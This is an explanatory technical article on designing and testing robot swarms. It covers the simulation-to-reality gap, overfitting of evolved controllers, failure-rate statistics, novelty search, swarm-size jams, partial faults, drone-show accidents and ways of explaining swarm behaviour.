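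Simulating each candidate more often doesn't help, because extra runs average out luck with starting positions and sensor noise but leave e(c) unchanged. Trying more candidates makes the winner more extreme and its expected error larger. An evolutionary search can do even worse than this example suggests, because it keeps modifying the candidates that score well and can exploit a simulator flaw more fully over many generations. One result is overdesign, where further search beyond some point improves the simulated score but no longer the real one. *Complexity Measures*, an article on open questions in automatic design, cites work by Birattari and colleagues that traced overdesign to the reality gap.

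### The 2021 comparison

Hasselmann and colleagues measured how much this matters for robot swarms. They tested nine versions of neuro-evolution: EvoStick, two versions each of CMA-ES and xNES, and four of NEAT. For comparison, they also tested the modular method Chocolate and an unoptimised random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

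The robots had five missions. The first three were to forage, to choose one of two black areas, and to pass through a gate in the right direction. In the fourth, the robots started at one end of the arena and had to be on a black area at the other end when time ran out. In the fifth, they had to gather in a white shelter with walls on three sides, near two black circles that served no purpose. Each design method produced ten controllers per mission and could use up to 200,000 simulated runs per controller. Across all methods, that makes 500 controllers and up to 100 million runs.

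All the methods used the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting conditions. The researchers then loaded the unmodified controllers onto 20 real e-pucks. They randomised the order of the experiments, scored them with an overhead camera and discarded no runs.

In simulation, every method clearly beat the random walk, and the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate or sometimes better. On the real robots, the networks did only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate, which also lost performance, but much less. The differences between the nine neuro-evolutionary methods disappeared as well, so choosing among them by simulated score would have brought no benefit.

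Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, later measured the drop for two of these missions, foraging and choosing a black area. The real score averaged 29% below the simulated one for Chocolate and 81% below it for EvoStick. These averages cover 20 controllers each, and an individual controller may lose more or less.

The random walk scored about the same in simulation as in reality. If the simulator had been badly wrong about how e-pucks drive and turn, the random walk's score should have changed too. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator is reasonably faithful, and that the networks did worse in reality because of overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted them to details of the simulator. The random walk is a limited check because its robots turn away from obstacles, so they seldom test how the simulator handles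 pushing and sliding. Its score is also low in simulation, which leaves little room for a drop.

Pushing and sliding did matter. Real robots running the evolved networks formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think friction is the likely reason, because simulated robots slip past each other and along walls, while real ones get stuck. The real e-pucks, unlike the simulated ones, also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, and the orderly circles seen in simulation became squashed and irregular. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together.

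Hasselmann and colleagues argue that correcting the simulator's friction to account for these failures may not help with other methods, missions or robots. Making the correction also requires someone to watch the controllers fail on real robots, which automatic off-line design is supposed to avoid.

The 2021 results come from one type of robot, one simulator and one laboratory, which also developed Chocolate and wrote its modules for this robot. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's smaller drop to its restricted set of possible controllers. But on the real robots, networks with 50 weights did no better than networks with 353, so the number of adjustable values is probably not the whole explanation. Chocolate's built-in obstacle avoidance may account for much of the difference, because it keeps robots off the walls. Testing evolved networks with the same avoidance routine would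 help to settle this. Members of the laboratory, including Kegeleirs and Garzon Ramos, have since studied what happens when controllers and design methods move from one robot platform to another (*Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*).

### Noise and early stopping

The classic remedy is to validate the simulator against real measurements and add a suitable amount of noise, an approach associated with Jakobi and colleagues in the 1990s. Researchers still use it. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), for example, rebuilt the e-puck robot in a new simulator and verified each component before evolving any controllers.

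Domain randomisation goes further by drawing new values for properties such as friction, mass or motor delay in each simulated run. A controller that works at only one value of friction then gets a poor average score. But this protects only against errors in the properties that somebody thought to vary. If the walls are slippery in every run, the robots can still rely on sliding along them, however noisy their sensors are. The methods in the 2021 comparison all had noise and random starting positions, and the networks still failed.

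Early stopping ends the search before the controller has adapted too closely to the simulator. Machine-learning researchers routinely use it against overfitting. Hasselmann and colleagues consider techniques of this kind the most promising direction for neuro-evolution, though they describe the evidence for swarms as preliminary. It is hard to know when to stop, because the simulated score keeps rising. Koos and colleagues instead ran occasional tests on real robots during the search and used the results to model where the simulator could be trusted. These tests give better information, but they require the robots and the arena to be available during the design process.

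### A second simulator

Ligot and Birattari propose scoring the finished controller in a different simulator from the one used in the search. They call this a pseudo-reality. It can be the same software with different noise settings. Kuckling and colleagues, for example, changed the noise in the sensors and wheels and the probability that a message gets lost.

To test the idea, Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions, along with the results of 1,385 runs on real e-pucks. They measured the error of each prediction as

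error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

An error of 1 means the prediction was off by as much as the real score, for example if it was twice as high.

| | Simulator used in the search | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Median error, neuro-evolution | almost 26 | 1 |
| Median error, modular methods | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Median error, human designers | 0.08 | 0.06 |
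| Picked the better of two controllers | 47% | 54% |
| The same, for two different kinds of controller | 51% | 67% |

For evolved networks, an error of 26 corresponds to a predicted score about six times the real one. The second simulator greatly reduced this error, but its typical prediction was still off by 100%. It made little difference for modular and hand-written controllers, because the original simulator already predicted their scores fairly well.

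Neither simulator was much use for ranking controllers of the same kind. When two evolved networks or two modular controllers were compared, each simulator gave the better one a higher score less than half the time. This may be partly because most controllers had only one run on real robots, so luck affected the real ranking too. The second simulator is more useful as a warning, since a controller whose score drops sharply when the noise settings change is likely to perform worse than expected on real robots.

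The second simulator predicts better because the search has not adapted to it, not because it is more realistic. Ligot and Birattari designed 80 new controllers, half in each simulator. If greater realism were the reason, using the second simulator for the search should have reduced the performance drop, but the average drop was 25% for Chocolate and 86% for EvoStick, about the same as with the original. The second simulator loses its advantage if designers keep revising controllers until they pass its test.

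The same caution applies to the predictor. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari had earlier tried both a fixed second simulator and one with randomly sampled settings. They tuned these by hand to reproduce the known performance drops of two methods on two missions, so success on those data could not show that the approach works more widely. The 2022 test is much stronger evidence, but all its controllers came from the same original simulator and ran on e-pucks. Ligot and Birattari expect such predictors to reduce the number of real experiments, not to replace them.

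### Simulating worse robots

In *Simulate Less, Expect More*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) deliberately made their simulated robots less capable than the real ones. They reasoned that if a swarm of poor robots succeeds in simulation, better robots should succeed in reality.

One study used small wheeled robots called Flockbots and a known controller for milling, in which the robots circle a common centre. The researchers measured the speeds and turning rates of five robots, then gave the simulated robots a wider spread of errors and a smaller field of view than the real ones had. They simulated many combinations of speed and turning rate for nine robots and mapped which ones led to stable milling, collisions or dispersal. Nine real robots milled on the first attempt at the setting chosen from the map. In nine real experiments across the map, five results matched the prediction, and the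 robots did better than predicted in the other four. The researchers had already used the method to rule out two other types of robot, because their simulated versions could not mill at all.

Nine experiments on one behaviour are a small sample, and the reasoning doesn't always hold. Vega and colleagues mention that bumblebees keep their nest at a stable temperature partly because individual bees respond at different thresholds. If differences between individuals can stabilise a group, exaggerating them in simulation may make the task easier instead of harder.

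In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to automatic search. Their controllers, much like those of Gauci and colleagues, each consisted of four numbers, and they searched for behaviours unlike any already found. They used eight wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. Before the search, they crashed robots into each other and into walls, and adjusted the simulated friction until the result looked right. They also limited the simulated speed to 9 cm/s because the real robots, which could drive at 20 cm/s, did not detect each other reliably at high speeds.

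Of 30 controllers from the adjusted simulator that produced a recognisable collective behaviour, 20 worked on the real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. Of 18 from the unadjusted simulator, 4 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three. Even for an ordinary behaviour, gathering in a cluster, only one of its five controllers worked. It also produced two behaviours that never worked on the real robots. In one, the robots slid along the walls, and in the other they milled around while slipping past each other.

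Hasselmann and colleagues found the same weakness in a different laboratory, with different robots and software. Even a controller defined by only four numbers can exploit a simulator. The search may have made this more likely by rewarding unusual behaviour. The success rates come from people judging whether the real swarm had reproduced each behaviour, so they do not predict a score. The preparation also required repeated tests on real robots, although one round of preparation may serve many later missions.

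The drone trial in *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* included a simple version of the same precaution, with real obstacles slightly smaller than the ones in training.

### Learned controllers on real robots since 2021

Outside swarm robotics, networks trained in simulation have performed very well on real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions, so the 2021 result cannot hold for neural networks in general. But these are single robots, and most of them don't have to handle collisions with the other members of a twenty-robot swarm.

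Much less evidence from hardware exists for swarms. Of the 34 studies listed in the tables of Kuckling's 2023 review, 16 used real robots. Díez and Aznar ran 100 simulated trials per condition to test how well their learned controllers cope with new environments, and note that large experiments with physical robots are difficult in practice.

Kraus and Kuckling report the result that conflicts most directly with the 2021 study. Their learned networks performed about as well on three TurtleBot 4 robots as in simulation, even though the networks, with two hidden layers of 64 nodes each, were larger than any multi-layer network that Hasselmann and colleagues started from. But a protection layer overrode the networks in the same situation in which the e-pucks got stuck, turning the robot on the spot until the way was clear. The missions were also simple, and used three robots rather than twenty.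 The experiment suggests that learned networks can transfer when something else handles collisions, which fits the idea that obstacle avoidance explains part of Chocolate's advantage.

Jin and colleagues' network works through the same high-level interface on simulated robots and on their eight real e-pucks. Because it doesn't set wheel speeds itself, differences in motors affect it less.

Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, tested learned driving policies in a simple simulation, in a more detailed one and on real 1:18-scale model cars, with 27 runs in each. Performance fell partly because the environment became more realistic and partly because the software differed. In the simple simulation, the network's commands moved the car directly, while in the other two settings a separate controller turned them into a path and followed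 it. Performance can therefore fall even when the simulated physics has no errors.

The cars got their positions from a ceiling camera, so they were not a swarm in the strict sense. Beerwerth and colleagues trained the policies with four cars. In early trials with about five real cars, collisions were so frequent that people had to keep intervening. The published comparison uses only three cars, so its results describe conditions under which the system was manageable.

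*IDEA* (2026) presents a method for making a robot's actions have the same effects in simulation as in reality, and reports no collisions in the real world. A result like that is more reassuring the more runs it is based on.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that a swarm has an unknown probability p of failing in any one run, where a failure might be a robot leaving the permitted area. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability equals 5%:

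p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, this gives the 26% mentioned earlier for the forbidden areas. A swarm that fails in 26% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If all n runs succeed and n is large, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 clean runs. At two minutes each, these take about ten hours, or more than three full charges of an e-puck's battery, not counting the time to return 20 robots to their starting positions. If one run fails, the total required rises to 473. Engineers have to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because continuing until the results look good invalidates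 the bound.

The test can also reject a good swarm. A swarm that fails only once in a thousand runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

The bound holds only for conditions like those of the test. Ten runs in one afternoon share the same floor, lighting and individual robots, so they give no bound for a wet lawn. The bound also applies only to the controller tested. Fiorella's software designs a new controller for every garden, so she could infer little about the next garden from 299 clean runs in one. To test the design method, she would need to draw 299 gardens from the class she expects to serve, design a controller for each and run it once. At two hours and twenty minutes per design on the computing cluster from the 2015 study, the design work alone would take 29 days.

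Simulated runs take much less time than real ones, and 2,995 without a failure may take only minutes. But they put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator, and the formula doesn't relate that rate to the one in reality. The two can differ greatly. Mattson and colleagues' wall-following swarm worked in the unadjusted simulator but never on the real robots, so more simulated runs would only have increased confidence in a wrong prediction.

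Engineers also can't use the runs that selected a controller to estimate its failure rate. They need new runs, made after the choice. If 1,000 candidates each fail in 26% of runs, about 49 of them will have a perfect record after ten runs by luck. A search that picks one of those 49 returns a controller with ten clean runs and a failure rate of 26%.

Real tests can become part of the selection in the same way. If a controller fails any of its 299 runs, the team will probably design another and test that. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, so we would expect one in twenty such controllers to pass. A team that reports the final test should therefore also report how many controllers failed before it.

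## Testing for behaviour nobody asked for

Counting runs without a failure works only for failures that somebody defined in advance. A swarm can stay within its permitted area for 299 runs and still do something nobody was looking for in every one of them.

The score is little help in detecting behaviour nobody asked for. Suppose the mission is to gather on a black circle, and a lamp stands behind the circle in every simulated run. One controller makes the robots wander and stop on black floor. Another makes them drive towards the lamp and jam together in front of it, which leaves most of them on the circle. Both may earn the same score. If someone moves the lamp across the room, the first swarm still gathers on the circle, but the second follows the lamp.

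Testers want to know what kinds of behaviour the robots can produce, and what conditions make a given controller switch from one kind to another.

### Novelty search

Novelty search is an evolutionary method that does without an objective function. It rewards a controller for behaving unlike the controllers tried before it:

1. Simulate each controller in the current generation and reduce its run to a few measurements, such as how spread out the robots are and how fast the group rotates. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, b.
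2. Find the k points closest to b in an archive of earlier runs, and calculate the mean distance to them.
3. Mutate and recombine the controllers with the largest mean distances to make the next generation.
4. Add the new points to the archive and return to step 1. Some versions add only points that are far enough from the existing ones.

The quantity in step 2 is

novelty(b) = (1/k) · [ d(b, a₁) + … + d(b, a_k) ]

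where a₁ to a_k are the nearest archived points and d is the distance between two points.

Suppose a search measures each swarm's spread and rotation from 0 to 1, and defines novelty as the average distance to the two nearest behaviours in its archive. The archive holds two tight, motionless clusters at (0.10, 0) and (0.15, 0.05) and one scattered, motionless swarm at (0.90, 0). A third cluster at (0.12, 0.02) has a novelty of 0.04. A rotating ring at (0.50, 0.80) has a novelty of 0.86, so the search breeds from the ring. Once the archive holds many rings, another ring has low novelty and the search favours other behaviours.

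At the end, a clustering algorithm sorts the archive into groups and picks a typical run from each for a person to look at.

### Mapping what simple robots can do

Which behaviours count as new depends on what is measured. Brown and colleagues (2018) studied the robots of Gauci and colleagues, which have one sensor and four wheel speeds. They chose five measurements: average speed, angular momentum, rotation around the group's centre, scatter around that centre, and how much the robots' distances from it vary. With these they found that the robots could mill, which nobody had known. But choosing the measurements took expertise in how robots move, and robots with other sensors may need different measurements.

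Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, replaced the five measurements with learned ones. They simulated 24 robots for 1,200 time steps and turned the robots' paths over the last 160 steps into a picture of 50 by 50 pixels. A neural network reduces each picture to five numbers. It learns from three pictures at a time: an anchor a, a similar picture p and a dissimilar one n. Training lowers

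loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

which reaches zero when the similar picture is closer to the anchor than the dissimilar one by at least the margin m. At first, software makes the similar pictures by cropping and rotating the anchor. Then a person sorts some of the pictures into known classes of behaviour or starts a new class, and the network learns to place pictures from the same class close together.

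Each search covered 100 generations of 100 controllers. For the original robots, the search found the same six classes of behaviour as the earlier work. Five are recognisable patterns: gathering, dispersing, milling, following the walls and chasing each other round a ring. The sixth, "random", has no clear pattern.

Mattson and Brown then gave the robots a second sensor at an angle to the first. Each sensor detected only whether another robot was in its line of sight, so a controller consisted of eight wheel speeds and the angle. They found two behaviours that, as far as they know, nobody had seen in such simple robots. In the nested cycle, an outer ring of robots encloses an inner ring that circles separately. In the concave path, the robots follow each other round a dented loop, and a robot turns inwards when only its front sensor detects another robot and outwards when both sensors do.

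The second sensor did not remove any of the old behaviours, because a controller can ignore it by using the same wheel speeds for every reading. Extra sensing can therefore widen the range of things a swarm might do, but cannot narrow it.

### What a map can rule out

A map like this shows some of the behaviours the simulated robots can produce, but not whether there are others. The concave path appeared once among 160 randomly drawn controllers, and occasionally in searches with the five handmade measurements. The search with the learned measurements never found this path, although it found more classes on average (6.1 against 5.1). Mattson and Brown think that other behaviours probably remain undiscovered.

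The network sometimes confuses different behaviours. On 200 labelled runs with two-sensor robots, it placed a picture closer to one of its own class than to one of another class in 74% of comparisons, compared with 68% for the handmade measurements. If the network places two different behaviours close together, the search may treat the second as already found and abandon it.

Random sampling can limit how common a behaviour is likely to be. If 160 randomly drawn controllers never show it, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.9% of all controllers produce it. Novelty search gives no such figure, because each generation depends on the one before. Even a tiny share is only mildly reassuring, since a design process does not draw controllers at random. If one controller in a million behaves badly but scores well, the process may well find it.

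The map also omits most of each run. A swarm that crosses a forbidden area and then forms a ring produces the same picture as one that went around the area. To save computing time, Mattson and Brown filtered out controllers whose robots move very slowly, stay where they started or ignore each other. This reduced the share of uninteresting runs in a random sample from 78% to 40%. But the filter may also remove behaviour that matters to people near the robots, such as a swarm standing still in a doorway and blocking their way.

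The map also shows behaviour in a simulator, in this case one without sensor noise or friction, where robots slide freely along walls and each other. It can include the wall-sliding that failed on Mattson and colleagues' real robots, and it leaves out the jams that e-pucks formed against walls.

The map is most useful as a list of behaviours to check for. An engineer who knows that the robots can mill can check whether a controller designed for gathering ever starts milling. A tester could also keep the controller fixed and use novelty search to vary the starting positions, the number of robots and the faults, looking for circumstances in which that swarm does something new.

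Designers can also build controllers from repertoires of behaviours found by novelty search. Garzón Ramos and Hauert cite work by Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) that does this in automatic modular design. Engineers can test such a repertoire before they have a mission for it. However, its modules come from a simulator, so they may not reflect the practical knowledge of the robot that went into Chocolate's handwritten modules.

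### More robots, then a collapse

Changing the number of robots is an easy way to take a swarm outside the conditions it was designed for. Performance usually rises with swarm size, peaks, and then falls as the robots get in each other's way. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated three systems many times at each size to see what happens around the peak.

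| Simulated task | Range tested | Runs per setting | Best performance | Some runs collapse from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing objects to a goal | 1 to 20 robots | 1,000 | About 6 robots | 10 robots |
| Moving as a group towards a light | 2 to 40 robots | 800 | About 15 robots | About 15 robots |
| Carrying goods on warehouse rails | Various arrival rates | 96 | Rises with traffic until jams begin | About 10,000 arrivals an hour |

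Beyond these points the runs split into two groups, which an average over all the runs would not show. With 16 robots pushing objects, some runs delivered everything to the goal and others jammed. In the warehouse, throughput was close to either the maximum or zero across a range of arrival rates.

In the light-seeking task, a robot can sense whether the light is visible but not where the light is. Robots in the light keep a larger distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade. Shaded robots therefore close in from behind, the lit robots in front move away from them, and the group drifts towards the light. When there are too many robots, they spend their time avoiding each other and the group gets stuck.

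Kuckling and colleagues describe such collapses with a model in which s robots work alone, g share space or a radio channel with others, and f are blocked. With N robots in total, g = N − s − f, and

ds/dt = −2k₁s² − k₂sg − k₃sf + k₄g

df/dt = 2k₅g² + k₆gf − k₇f

The numbers k₁ to k₇ are rates, and the products stand for encounters. Two lone robots that meet start sharing (s²), and robots that are sharing can block each other (g²) or get caught behind one that is already blocked (gf), so a jam grows faster as more robots are blocked. The last term in each equation stands for robots getting free again.

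With Kuckling and colleagues' illustrative rates, the number of robots working alone peaks in a swarm of 31, where the equations give about 28 working alone and 2 blocked. For 35 robots, they give about 18 working alone and 15 blocked.

If lone robots start sharing more slowly, the equations have two stable states for some values of N, one flowing and one jammed. Which state the swarm reaches depends on its history, so removing the last few robots added may not clear a jam. The model can also stay near the flowing state for a long time before it collapses, so a two-minute test might end too early to show the collapse. The rates were not measured, and all three sets of results come from simulations. The warehouse is only partly a swarm, because it may use some central coordination.

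Optimisation tends to make this problem worse. A process that can choose the number of robots, as Waffle does, will favour swarm sizes near peak performance, which can be very close to the size at which performance collapses. A process with a fixed number, such as 20 e-pucks in 4.91 square metres, tests its controller at only one density. Kuckling and colleagues kept the space constant in all three tasks, so they varied swarm size and density together. A swarm of 40 robots may work well in an arena twice as large but jam in the original one. Some formal proofs cover every swarm size at once, but in simulation each size has to be tested separately.

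### Broken robots that still signal

People often expect a swarm to be safe because it has robots to spare, and this is true when robots fail completely. If a mission needs 15 of 20 robots, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing during the mission, the chance that more than five fail is about one in 30 million.

A robot that partly fails can disrupt a swarm more than one that fails completely. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) showed that in a swarm moving as a group towards a light, a robot whose motors have failed but whose signals still work can hold the whole group in place. The rule that keeps the robots together keeps pulling the healthy ones back to the broken one. If the robot had lost all power, the others would have treated it as an obstacle and left it behind.

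Extra robots add risk when a fault in a single robot can stop the mission. If each robot independently has a 1% chance of developing such a fault, the chance that the mission stops is 18% with 20 robots and 63% with 100.

The two-state machine built from Chocolate's modules has the same weakness. Its robots drive towards their neighbours and stop on black floor. A robot whose motors have failed on grey floor still counts as a neighbour, so it may draw the others into a cluster around it, away from the black patch. If the search used only working robots, the score did not reward controllers for avoiding this. Designers can add faults to the simulator, but a fair test then needs different faults, because the controllers were designed with the first ones.

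### One cause, many machines

These calculations assume that the robots fail independently. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. If each drone had an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten would fall in a typical show, and 89 would almost never fall.

Skymagic, which ran the show, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency, according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. The company said this made the drones' positions less accurate, so some began fail-safe landings. Others reached the virtual boundary of the show area, shut down and fell into the water. Skymagic had not encountered the problem in testing, in rehearsal or in the checks just before take-off. DroneXL (2026) reports that six drones came down on the boardwalk but nobody was hurt. The explanation is still the company's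 own, as Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year.

The drones did not organise themselves, although the word "swarm" appears in much of the coverage. DroneXL explains that a choreographed fleet like this one holds its formation because each drone uses satellite positioning and a link to the ground to keep correcting its position towards an assigned point. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes Skymagic as saying that its pilots stopped the whole fleet in the air and then sent the unaffected drones home. The accident is evidence about how a shared cause can affect many similar machines, but not about emergent behaviour.

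An earlier accident, at a Melbourne show in July 2023, has an established cause. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* describes how the show lost 427 of its 500 drones in wind more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots. The drones followed timed waypoints about 1.5 m apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so drones that the wind pushed out of place collided. Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, 45 drones reported errors. Less than two minutes later, the ground station lost contact with almost 400 within twenty seconds.

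The crew had flown a test the evening before, mainly to check for radio interference. The wind was already too strong, so they cut the test down to ten drones hovering at 10 m. On the day, they measured the wind only at ground level, where it stayed below the limit, so neither check tested how 500 drones would fly at show height.

A fail-safe that works for one machine may be dangerous for hundreds. Each Melbourne drone could fly back to its launch point automatically, but according to the ATSB, sending the whole fleet back at once would probably have caused many collisions.

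Robots in a swarm can fail together from a common cause. If they all run copies of one controller, they share every flaw in it. A change in lighting can also make twenty ground sensors mistake grey floor for black at the same moment.

### Compromised robots

An attacker who takes over one robot could disrupt the swarm without breaking the robot. For example, the robot could transmit under several identities, so that its neighbours count more robots than there are and switch behaviour at the wrong time. If the robots exchange programs or genomes, as in embodied evolution, the attacker's version may spread. Garzón Ramos and Hauert note that real-world swarms may need security measures to protect themselves and others.

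Random faults are a poor test of how a swarm handles an attack, because an attacker will choose the most damaging message instead of a typical one. Testers can look for that message with the same tools that designed the swarm. In a swarm of 20, they keep the controller fixed on 19 robots and let a search design the twentieth to minimise the group's score or maximise the frequency of its violations. Even if the search finds nothing, a cleverer attacker may still succeed.

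### A test plan

For a controller designed for 20 e-pucks in the usual arena, a test plan might vary six things:

| What to vary | Three settings |
|---|---|
| Size | Half, the same or twice the floor area, with the number of robots in proportion |
| Density | Half, the same or twice as many robots per square metre |
| Single faults | None; one robot with dead motors that still signals; one whose ground sensors always read grey |
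| Common causes | None; half of all messages lost; every ground sensor misreading the floor |
| Layout | As designed; black patches moved; lamp moved |
| Others on the floor | Nobody; a person or animal walking through; one robot sending false messages |

These settings make 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Simulating 100 two-minute runs of each makes 72,900 runs, which would take about 50 minutes on the computing cluster from the 2015 study. The larger swarms would take longer.

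Running every combination once on real robots would take more than 24 hours, not counting the time to reset the arena. A standard orthogonal array can reduce this to 18 combinations that still include every pair of settings at least once. The largest may need 80 robots. Testers can add the combinations that did worst in simulation and use the statistics for clean runs to decide how often to repeat each one.

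Testers should record each run's score, every violation of a limit and a few measurements of the swarm's behaviour, such as scatter and rotation. They should then check the distribution of scores, because two separate groups are a sign of the split that Kuckling and colleagues found. A few runs at high density should last an hour or more, in case the swarm works at first and jams later.

Test results can provide operating limits, such as a maximum number of robots per square metre or a minimum share of messages that must get through. A person or a program then has to check during the mission that those limits are being met. In Melbourne, the ground station displayed the wind speed but gave no warning when it exceeded the limit, and the pilot did not know that the wind speed was displayed.

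## Explaining what a designed swarm does

When a swarm does something odd, people ask for an explanation, and they may mean any of three things:

- What rule does each robot follow?
- Why does the group behave as it does when every robot follows that rule?
- Why did the swarm do this particular thing on this occasion?

Suppose twenty robots running the two-state machine built from Chocolate's modules end a run in a cluster on grey floor. Anyone can read their controller, but it gives only the rule each robot follows, which is to drive towards neighbours and stop on black. Explaining why such robots sometimes cluster in the wrong place requires a model of the group or many simulations. Explaining this particular cluster requires a record of the run, which might show that one robot's motors had failed and the others had gathered around it.

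### A cockroach model of an evolved network

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues studied a neural network that had evolved to make ten simulated e-pucks gather on one of two black circles (*Analysing an Evolved Robotic Behaviour Using a Biological Model*, 2012). The network had 12 inputs, no hidden layer and no memory. The score depended only on how unevenly the robots divided between the circles, not on how they came to agree on one.

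The researchers first watched the robots. On white floor, a robot drives in a wide curve that tightens when other robots are nearby. On black floor, it drives in a loop that gets tighter as more robots join it. A robot alone on a black circle soon drives off the edge, while one in a crowd almost spins on the spot, so robots leave small groups and stay in large ones.

To check this numerically, the researchers borrowed a model that Amé and colleagues had developed for cockroaches choosing a shelter. For an area that holds x individuals and has room for S,

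probability of joining = μ(1 − x/S)

probability of leaving = θ / (1 + ρ(x/S)²)

They estimated both probabilities from 200 simulated runs and fitted the constants μ, θ and ρ. Each circle had room for 29 robots. With the fitted values, a robot alone on a circle is about 15 times as likely to leave as a robot on a circle with ten robots. The leaving formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the measured probabilities, but the joining formula accounted for only 56%, and its fit was not statistically significant.

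Francesca and colleagues then used the model to predict what would happen in other conditions, and ran 1,000 simulations of the robots for each. With nine to eleven robots, the predictions were good. With 13 or more, the robots usually split between the circles. The model predicts a split only when one circle is too small for all the robots, so an engineer relying on it would have wrongly expected twenty robots to gather on one circle.

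The researchers suggest that the network exploited the regular layout of the arena, and that the robots could sense each other across too much of it. Another possible reason is the input for the number of neighbours, n, which is 1 − 2/(1 + eⁿ). It reaches 0.96 at four neighbours and 0.99 at five, so a robot with six neighbours receives almost the same input as one with fifteen. Two medium-sized groups could then hold their members about equally well.

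### What a network responds to

Another approach is to measure how much each input affects a network's output. SHAP, a widely used method, does this by averaging an input's contribution over different combinations of the other inputs.

Kaiser (2024), in *Learning from Evolution*, applied it to networks that help 20 simulated robots decide whether a tiled floor is mostly black or mostly white. Each robot regularly updates its opinion based on its neighbours' opinions, the colour of the floor beneath it and its own previous opinion. Ten separate evolutionary runs each produced a network that led the swarm to the right answer in all six of its evaluations. Seven of these networks relied most on the neighbours, two on the floor and one on the robot's previous opinion, a difference that could not be inferred from their scores.

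Kaiser used the analysis to write a simple rule by hand:

choose white if 0.75w + 0.25g ≥ 0.5

Here w is the share of neighbours that favour white, and g is 1 on white floor and 0 on black. A reader can work out by hand that this rule is biased towards white. If two-thirds of the neighbours favour white, the robot chooses white whatever the floor colour, but if two-thirds favour black, it chooses black only when it is standing on black. Kaiser therefore also wrote a second rule, which treats the colours alike.

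The table gives the share of runs in which all robots agreed on the right colour, on floors where the two colours were almost equally common:

| Controller | Mostly black floor | Mostly white floor |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved networks (median) | 85.8% | 59.2% |
| First handwritten rule | 69.5% | 80.9% |
| Second handwritten rule | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| Copy a random neighbour | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Follow the majority of neighbours | 61.1% | 61.1% |

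Most of the evolved networks also favoured one colour, but this was not obvious from their weights. The bias did not affect accuracy on the easier floors used for evolution, and became clear only in harder tests. Kaiser also says that the analysis did not reveal the networks' complete strategy. SHAP identifies which inputs matter, but not how the network combines them.

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) try to explain the group's behaviour starting from the individual robot's. They first use SHAP to find the inputs that matter, then retrain the network without those inputs to see whether the collective behaviour collapses. To study the group, they place an imaginary robot that the others cannot detect at every point in the arena. They give the network the readings the robot would have there and plot the network's output as a map.

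In one task, simulated prey learned to avoid predators. They lost a point for each collision with a predator and received a small penalty for moving. They formed herds, although nothing rewarded them for staying together. The map showed that the prey steer towards the lines where the two nearest predators are equally far away. Because all the prey head for the same few lines, they end up together.

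The other task was to fill a target shape. The map's highest values were at first in the empty middle of the shape, then moved to the edge as the middle filled up. However, the map plots the output of the critic, which the robots do not use after training, so it is only indirect evidence of what they will do.

### Recovering a controller from observation

Sometimes the observer does not have the controller at all, for example when watching animals or someone else's robots. Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022), in *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, search for a behaviour tree that reproduces what a video shows:

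1. Take the path of each individual and calculate eight measurements of the group at every time step, such as its centre, its radius and the average distance to the nearest neighbour.
2. Generate 50 random trees. Each combines three of nine prewritten motions, which include gathering, dispersing, moving at random and heading north-east.
3. Simulate 20 robots with each tree for 100 seconds, and compare their measurements with those from the video.
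4. Keep the three closest trees, produce the rest of the next generation by recombining and mutating good ones, and repeat for 30 generations.

Alharthi and colleagues tested this on simulated paths rather than real footage. They generated 100 trees at random, ran them in the same simulator and tried to recover each tree from the robots' movements. The method recovered 75 exactly. It recovered 70 with four motions per tree, 57 with five and 43 with six.

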